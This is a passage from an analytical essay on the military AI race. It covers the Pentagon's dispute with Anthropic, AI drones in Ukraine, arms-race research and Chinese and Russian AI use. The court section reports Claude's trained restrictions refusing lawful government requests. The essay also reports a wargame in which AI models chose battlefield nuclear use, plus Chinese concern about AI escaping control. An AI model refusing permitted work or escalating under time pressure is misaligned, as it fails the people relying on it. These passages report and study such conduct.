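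The department replied that a supplier should not restrict lawful use. Elected leaders are accountable for how the country fights, and courts and Congress can check them, whereas the public does not elect a company's board. In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" lie with the president and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

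Michael objected that no commander could stop to call Anthropic with a missile 90 seconds away. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. When a similar account appeared in the press, Anthropic called it false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

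Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke a law that lets the government compel essential suppliers. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was a necessity.

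Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Both men accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk and trying to dictate to the military, but neither mentioned China or any other rival.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The outcomes differed, partly because the laws are different and partly because the judges considered different risks.

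Judge Rita Lin's case in San Francisco concerned a 2010 law on adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's four-page risk assessment warned of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic had shown that it cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin cited an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, saying that a deal was "very close". She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

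The appeals court in Washington considered the designation under a 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case ran, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during the war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. He thought the Pentagon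 had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two rulings mostly concern different ways Claude could fail the military, though they seem to contradict each other on whether it could. Lin was answering the charge that Anthropic might access a running system and sabotage it, which it has no means of doing. Katsas was also concerned with refusals that result from the model's training, which can happen without any action by Anthropic while the system is running. Such refusals are a real problem for a soldier who depends on the answer, but they can occur with any AI model trained to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon tests each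 version before using it. The limits in the contract were promises by the customer that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, so removing them would not have changed how Claude behaved.

A Lawfare analysis published before either ruling took a similar position. It accepted that Claude raised worrying questions about a supplier's reliability, but concluded that the designation went further than the law allows.

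Both rulings stand for now. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court the two designations were "distinct agency actions". Lin's order lifted the government-wide ban and the bar on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of military systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by mid-November. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, had filed briefs supporting the company, as had retired senior officers.

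### Who decides is a separate question

Neither Hegseth's complaint that an unelected company wanted a veto nor Katsas's fear of a failed operation depends on a race. Hegseth's complaint would be just as strong if China scrapped its military AI, and a person can accept or reject it whether they think America must race or the military should move slowly.

The race argument is relevant to the dispute only insofar as the two limits would have weakened the US military. The limit on surveillance of Americans would probably have weakened it very little. The effect of the limit on autonomous weapons depends on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, which the two sides dispute. If it is too unreliable, the Pentagon lost nothing it could have used in 2026. If it is reliable enough, or soon will be, the limit could weaken the military in a war.

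In January Hegseth insisted that his forces have "the latest and greatest AI models", but in March he excluded Anthropic altogether, which makes some of the best. Horowitz asks how the country gains from losing a leading company's talent and technology. The Pentagon can answer that it would rather have a slightly weaker model that it fully controls. That is a respectable choice, but someone who makes it does not believe that speed matters more than everything else. Other parts of the government seem to have decided differently. Lin cites press reports that the NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the company was still under designation.

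Hegseth's remark about other suppliers is a race argument about companies instead of countries: if Anthropic holds back, another company will sell the Pentagon what it wants. The independence premise held up well here. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and eight companies had agreements by May. OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater". Anthropic's stand may have helped make such terms normal if OpenAI's terms do bind the Pentagon, but if they only restate existing law, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed who got the contract.

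### Companies that make the argument themselves

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 the company removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

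This argument gives Google some reason to sell military software to democratic governments, but not to drop its promise to avoid surveillance that breaks international norms, unless democracies need to break those norms to lead. Google's new principles still refer to international law and human rights, so the company may have wanted more room for judgement. Business is another likely motive, since the rivals most likely to take contracts from Google were American. During 2024, OpenAI relaxed its ban on military work, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began supplying its own models to those agencies through Palantir.

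Anthropic makes the argument more fully than Google does. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying adversaries advanced chips, and then use that lead to win other countries over. In January 2026 he added that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance entirely, but found autonomous weapons a harder case because they can help defend a democracy.

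Amodei accepts the race argument for weapons, where its logic is roughly strongest, and rejects it for surveillance at home, where it is weaker. His public statement of 26 February was more open to autonomous weapons than most reports of the dispute suggested. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. He and Hegseth disagree more about when the weapons will be ready, and who should judge that, than about whether to build them.

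The argument also underlies Anthropic's existence. The company has long reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, it dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. Hegseth could have used the same reasoning against it. If careful companies should stay in the race so that careless ones do not win, then a careful company should also stay in the Pentagon, where its refusal only makes room for others. Anthropic has to answer that some uses are harmful enough to refuse even when a competitor will step in. On that view, the cost premise can fail even when every other premise holds.

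## Does faster military use of AI make a country safer?

Hegseth's strategy assumes the military that adopts AI fastest will be safer. That is true only if both the advantage premise and the cost premise hold for military AI. Ukraine offers the best evidence on the advantage premise, because two armies have used AI against each other there for years and outsiders can check some of the results.

### What AI has added in Ukraine

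The main benefit so far is protection against jamming. A soldier steers a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, and the enemy tries to jam the radio link, which is weakest when the drone is near the ground, close to the target. With AI guidance, the soldier picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone locks on to the target's image and flies the last stretch even if the link fails.

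*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI-enabled autonomy raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army's average use falls from between six and seven drones per hit to 1.3. That roughly fits a separate CSIS figure of one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

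These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and a strike counts as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the hit rate without AI. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters that manually flown drones were hitting 30–50% of the time. A 75% hit rate is less than double the middle of that range, while CSIS reports a three- or fourfold gain. Pilots' skill may explain part of the gap, since AI guidance helps novices more than experts.

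In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most had used AI guidance. The Hornet is an American drone with a range of more than 200 km. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission behind the 2019 slides on Chinese surveillance, founded the company that makes it.

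AI also helps armies find targets. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a Ukrainian system called Avengers that scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. In a 2024 study of an American army corps, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that about 20 people using AI software could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both figures measure output rather than how many of the targets were correct.

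It is harder to show that any of this has moved the front line, because nobody has separated AI's contribution from other causes. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington think tank, credits Hornets with much of the recent damage to Russian supply routes. According to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), Russian forces gained 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 but only 2.9 a day in the same months of 2026, and in April they lost more ground than they took. But ISW says the slowdown had several causes. Ukrainian staff planned better, Ukrainian drones had spent months attacking Russian air defences and drone crews, and in February SpaceX cut Russian troops off from its Starlink satellite service.

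Much of what drones achieve also has little to do with AI. Ukraine's former defence minister says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure covers drones of every kind. Drones can also avoid jamming if they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cables are heavy and limit a drone's range, so AI guidance matters most for distant targets.

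### Does it pay to be first?

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a Harvard student debate in which the team defending the Trump administration argued that technological inferiority was the greatest danger and that moving first was the best deterrent. On this view, a rival that expects to lose will not start a war, and acting now on an imperfect strategy is better than waiting for a perfect one. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not make a country secure.

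A lead deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, believes it would decide a war, and expects it to last. Software makes this difficult because a state has to demonstrate its best system to deter anyone, and doing so helps others copy or counter it. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently and so go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They also cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

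The war in Ukraine suggests that leads last months rather than years. CSIS found that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes much longer. Early in 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubikon pioneered attacks on moving supply vehicles well behind the front. By August Ukraine was hunting Rubikon's operators, and by the spring of 2026 it was attacking supply lines more effectively than Russia. ISW calls this advantage "notably not permanent" and quotes a Russian military blogger who doubts that Russia can adapt within six to 12 months. A year's lead can help a country already at war a great deal, but it is a weak basis for deterring a war that might be years away.

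Copying military AI is also cheap. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood whose first version reportedly cost about $300. Volunteers designed it in garages, and the state paid for mass production once it had worked in combat. Every mass-produced version has basic AI homing. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 of the second model and roughly 400 Lancets, which are older, more sophisticated drones that cost around $50,000 each.

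Bondar finds that Russia adapts models that Western and Chinese companies have released for anyone to use, rather than trying to compete in the most advanced AI. Of 705 AI-related components that investigators found in Russian drones, more than half came from companies based in the United States. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips. The gains in drone guidance are therefore poor evidence for Hegseth's 30-day rule on installing new commercial models. That rule may help with planning or intelligence work, but somebody needs to measure the benefit.

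Fast copying reduces the reward for being first, but going without the technology is still dangerous. An army whose drones fail under jamming is in serious trouble against one whose drones keep working. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the advantage premise, in which lacking the capability is a serious disadvantage but being a close second is usually tolerable. Being a close second still requires factories, trained operators and the habit of changing equipment quickly.

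Kempkey and colleagues separate two claims that people often treat as one. They call the evidence "strong" that wars such as Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they call the claim that this makes war between great powers more likely "contested". One reason is that cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on armoured assaults in Ukraine, and a technology that favours defenders should make war less tempting. These ratings are the judgements of three researchers who reviewed the literature, not statistical estimates. The distinction is still useful because a state can be right that its rivals are learning fast and wrong about what follows from that.

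### How haste can harm the side that hurries

In January 2026 Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the Pentagon now treats as "operational risks", and said "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In May 2025 he had already cut the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons from 94 staff to 46, saying that this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. No public investigation has traced an accident to the cut, but faults that testers would have caught can take years to appear.

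Hegseth's defenders reply that delay also kills people. Marines in Iraq asked for blast-resistant trucks in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007. Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, concluded that roadside bombs had killed or injured hundreds of marines unnecessarily in the meantime. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later argued that the trucks saved no more lives than cheaper armoured vehicles. Gayl was right that a slow process can kill people. But if Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the Pentagon then rushed to buy a very expensive vehicle of little extra value, and better testing might have revealed this.

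The reply about delay is most persuasive for a country under attack. Ukraine still tests its weapons, because its soldiers use them against the enemy every day and tell the makers what failed. A bad drone wastes some money, and the next version may arrive within weeks. The United States has no such source of information in peacetime. If it skips trials, it may discover its weapons' faults in the first days of a war over Taiwan, when there is little time to correct them.

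Trials of American drone boats have revealed both software failures and human error, Reuters reported in August 2025. During a naval test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. The navy wanted swarms of these boats quickly because of China. Both accidents happened during trials, where nobody was shooting and rescuers were close by.

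Even a reliable system can do harm if its users stop checking it. In a 2025 experiment in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all the participants had completed 20 hours of AI training. An earlier experiment was closer to combat. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission, then gave them random advice from a robot. People reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

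CSIS counts it as a benefit that soldiers can learn to use an AI-guided drone in as little as 30 minutes. That is not enough time to learn when the software is likely to be wrong.

Faster decisions could also turn a crisis into a war. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. No model ever surrendered, but all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The crises were invented and involved no human advisers, and newer models may behave differently, but the results suggest that time pressure can affect a model's advice as well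 as a person's.

Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Officers needed time to assess each one before they could rule it out. If both sides use AI to shorten the time between a warning and a response, they also leave less time to find out whether the warning is false.

In all these cases, the side that hurries suffers at least part of the harm. Russia's V2U, the drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, mostly harms others. Bondar concludes that Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U although it has caused civilian casualties. A government that counts only its own losses may find that the cost premise holds even for a weapon that often hits the wrong people.

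### Do arms races lead to war?

If hurrying helps to start an arms race, the worst possible result is war. In 1979, Michael Wallace made the first influential attempt to measure how often arms races end in war. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, multiplied the rates at which the two sides' military spending had grown beforehand, and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

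Other researchers soon objected to how he counted. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a war of three powers against four could count as 12 wars. Most of his evidence therefore came from the two world wars. Paul Diehl (1983) merged such pairs into single disputes and defined a mutual build-up more simply, as average growth of at least 8% a year on both sides over three years. With these changes, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow a build-up.

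Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by applying both approaches to great-power disputes up to 1993. She found that disputes were still more likely to become wars after a build-up. In many of Diehl's exceptions, the same states still went to war within five years. The pattern largely disappeared after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

All three had started with disputes, which leaves out any rival so well deterred that no dispute arose. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) therefore started with a list of rival states and looked for arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They counted an arms race only when both sides increased spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for three years running. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to fight wars. This finding seriously challenges the view that arms races keep the peace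 through deterrence.

The link between arms races and war doesn't prove that the arms caused the wars, since states also arm because they expect to fight. Britain and Germany both rearmed quickly before 1939, which counts as an arms race that ended in war, but less British rearmament would hardly have stopped Hitler. Kempkey and colleagues cite Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) for the finding that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, and they point out that the AI competition between America and China falls squarely within one.

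Newer work on nuclear weapons is somewhat more reassuring. Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, notes that nuclear arms races have not led "inexorably" to nuclear war, though he thinks they sustain hostility and create many other risks. Military AI is now in the early stages of a build-up, and he also cites the view that a build-up is most dangerous at this point, before rivals have set up hotlines and learned to manage crises.

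These studies measured budgets and soldiers, and AI is a small part of any military budget. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that spending on military AI was far too low to count as an arms race by the usual standards. The rates of war in these studies can't be used to make a forecast for AI, but they do give a reason to doubt that two rivals who both hurry will both end up safer.

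### Which uses to speed up

Faster adoption of military AI is easiest to justify for supply work. Ukraine's ground robots, which mainly carry supplies and bring back the wounded, completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. People still steer most of them by remote control, so better navigation software could save more lives. If a robot gets lost with a load of ammunition, commanders can usually recover from the mistake.

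There is also good reason to adopt AI quickly for defence against missiles and drones, because the attacker sets the pace. Varenikova (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025. An interceptor may cost a few thousand dollars and destroy a drone worth tens of thousands. However, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) describes Russian plans, disclosed by President Zelensky, to spend $12 billion on more jet drones and similar weapons. Automatic defences also need careful testing. In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

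Guidance that steers a drone to a target a person has chosen has the strongest battlefield evidence, and countries facing invasion have good reason to buy it quickly. The case for quickly adopting software that suggests targets is weaker. It saves a great deal of staff work, but armies should adopt it only as fast as they can train people to reject bad suggestions. They can measure how well people do this by planting errors, as Qazi did.

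The evidence does not support rushing to field weapons that choose their own targets. In mid-2025, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart without human help. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. The technology has since improved. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry's account of drones that take over their own navigation and targeting once they reach an assigned area. If no operator then approves the target, these are autonomous weapons. They may be very effective against convoys on military supply roads, but neither Ukraine nor Russia has published how often such drones hit the wrong vehicle. Until one of them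 does, a country that is not at war has more to gain from measuring that error rate than from being first to field the drones.

The case for faster military use of AI is weakest for advice on nuclear weapons. Extra minutes to decide are valuable in themselves, and no battlefield result from Ukraine suggests that a government would be safer with less time.

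## Are today's rivals proceeding anyway?

China and Russia already use AI to watch their own citizens, and both are putting it into weapons. It is much less certain that the Chinese government is racing to build the most powerful general models. Outsiders can photograph street cameras and take apart crashed drones, but they have to infer a government's ambitions for future AI from its plans, spending and what its officials publish.

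### Surveillance at home and for export

China has recently spent more on internal security than on defence, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). Most, if not all, of its large cities are full of cameras that can recognise people by their faces or the way they walk.

Police in Xinjiang, in China's far west, have gone furthest with mass surveillance, mainly of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officers there used. The app connected to a central system that combined records from cameras, checkpoints and phones. The system could flag people without any prior suspicion of a crime, for things such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. Officers then received instructions through the app to investigate them.

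Chinese law limits face recognition, but mainly when businesses use it. Under rules that took effect on 1 June 2025, a company needs separate consent to scan a face and can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. It may not put face recognition cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets, and it must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms.

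The police have much more freedom. China's 2021 privacy law lets state bodies handle personal data without consent when their legal duties require it, and without telling the person if notice would interfere with those duties. The 2025 rules don't change those powers, and they permit cameras in public places for "public security", a term the police can interpret broadly.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy surveillance technology too. Probasco and her co-authors found one PLA request for storage for five million faces, and another for software that could recover deleted information from phones. Most of the camera requests seem to be for guarding bases. The researchers often couldn't tell whether the PLA meant to use the phone software to watch its own soldiers, civilians or both.

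Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, and 32 with technology from American ones. In 2025 researchers analysed a leak of more than 100,000 files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for filtering and monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. Its customers included Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan.

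Russian police use Moscow's cameras to find protesters. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that face recognition had played an important part in hundreds of arrests. That July the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the police had tracked down after he rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist.

Observation therefore supports the rival premise for domestic surveillance, but outsiders can't observe how well the systems work. Estimates of the number of cameras in China run to hundreds of millions, but nobody outside the government knows how many of them feed face-recognition software or how often the software is wrong. The independence premise needs a small correction, because the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had sold Chinese police much of the technology they used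 to build their surveillance systems. Beijing would have watched its people anyway, but without those sales it might have taken longer to do it this well.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest full American assessment, mostly covers events of 2024. The Pentagon reports that the PLA kept investing in AI for drones, intelligence, cyber operations and advice to commanders. AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appeared in Chinese exercises. But the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for using them in war, and was studying both sides in Ukraine for ideas.

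Probasco and her co-authors collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Many of the requests concerned detecting ships and submarines, and others were for tools to jam satellite signals or to make and detect deepfakes.

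These notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants but not of what it has, because they do not record whether a product worked or reached a unit. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. None of the notices was for a major weapon, and the collection leaves out anything classified.

The notices also provide some evidence about whether American restraint would change much. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI advice for commanders partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgement. It wants better underwater sensors because American submarines are hard to find. It would have both motives even if the Pentagon bought no AI. That supports the independence premise for these uses, though the notices don't show whether American haste affects how fast the PLA moves or how much it leaves to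 machines.

Chinese specialists see plenty of problems with military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles to it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and defence engineers and academics wrote most of the rest. They complained of badly managed data, inadequate sensors, weak testing standards and networks that might fail in a war. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military. They also worried that unreliable AI might start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops.

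*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Their authors were still complaining about scarce data and about commanders who did not understand AI, but the review found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control, two dangers that Western writers raise routinely.

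The PLA may have become less cautious between the two studies. But the researchers chose their articles differently, and Bresnick had warned that censorship could increasingly keep doubts out of print. Journal articles are also an uncertain guide to what the armed forces do.

Outsiders' evidence consists of spending, requests for bids, exercises and a large military literature. From this they infer that the PLA wants AI at every stage of the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and hitting it. The Pentagon's statement that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 is also an inference, based on Chinese goals. Outsiders don't know how much AI the PLA has in regular service or how well it would perform against a capable enemy. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no battlefield results to examine.

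### Russian weapons in Ukraine

Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described its parts, which included an American Nvidia computing module on a Chinese-made circuit board. The drone can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

Arbel and Tokson write that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. This is much stronger evidence for the claim that rivals will proceed anyway than anything public about China. But a drone with that ability can also attack a target that an operator has picked, so it remains unknown how often Russian commanders let the drones choose.

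Russia has fielded autonomous weapons without a leading AI model of its own, so a country's position in advanced AI is a poor guide to whether it will field them. Russia has also resisted binding limits on these weapons at the United Nations. But it is fighting an army that builds similar drones, so we can't infer from its conduct in that war what it would do if its opponents held back.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

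In late 2026 the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. Around the start of the year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Such estimates compare only released models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on what the leading laboratories are still testing in private.

Probasco and her co-authors warn that the PLA could put AI to use faster than the American military, even if American companies keep making the best models.

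Part of China's progress comes from copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in defence work.

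If American advances help Chinese companies catch up, what China can build depends partly on what America builds, which complicates the race argument. If America slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy but more time to catch up on their own. DeepSeek has shown that it can make real improvements itself, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The other constraint on Chinese companies is chips. The Department of Defense judged that China was behind the West in the most advanced AI chips through 2024, although Beijing put another $47.5 billion into its semiconductor fund in May 2024. In some of its requests, the PLA specifies chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Bresnick concludes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that American export controls have impeded China's ambitions "to some degree".

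Washington has repeatedly loosened those controls, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and at other times has tightened them. Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. They may be right, but their argument is hard to reconcile with the view that falling behind China in AI would be a catastrophe.

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no target for building superintelligence. Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's main objective is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training",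 according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to expect AGI but not AI that far exceeds people.

Chinese officials have also begun to write about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe. That month the government published the third version of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of control as a risk. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

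On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves very rapidly, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

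The essay does not call for China to slow down. A government can fear losing control of AI and still hurry to build it, as several American companies do. The new caution is better evidence against the moral form of the race argument, which assumes the rival is indifferent to safety, than against the claim that the rival will proceed. If Beijing is worried about the same disaster as Washington, the two have something to negotiate about.

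### Does a race exist?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, argues that the race between America and China began as a fiction, and that people in the West did most to spread it. Rendall and his co-authors quote him as saying that the story of a China locked in a contest for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is only about that contest, so it is consistent with what the procurement notices show about Chinese drones and sensors.

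On that goal, the evidence mostly supports him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a race in a series of essays in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his warning about what could happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Even he wrote of Chinese mobilisation as something that might happen later. In another passage the paper quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The two disagree more about whether America should act as though China had already mobilised than about what China was doing in 2024.

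Other critics object to the word "race" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) described AI as a collection of methods that can recognise a face or compose a symphony. They could not see what the United States and China were racing towards, or what winning would mean. They compared the anxiety about China with American fears of Japan's economy in the 1980s. They also expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to weapons for the foreseeable future, which now looks too modest given how AI guidance has improved drones in Ukraine.

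Arbel and Tokson similarly argued in 2026 that competition in military AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race, and that one side could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling the other.

The argument that an AI arms race has no finish line is a good reply to politicians who promise victory. It is a weaker reply to the claim that rivals are proceeding, because the nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and the two sides still built tens of thousands of warheads. Pascal and Hwang themselves described China's pursuit of military AI as "aggressive" and wanted the United States to stay ahead while talking to Beijing about the dangers.

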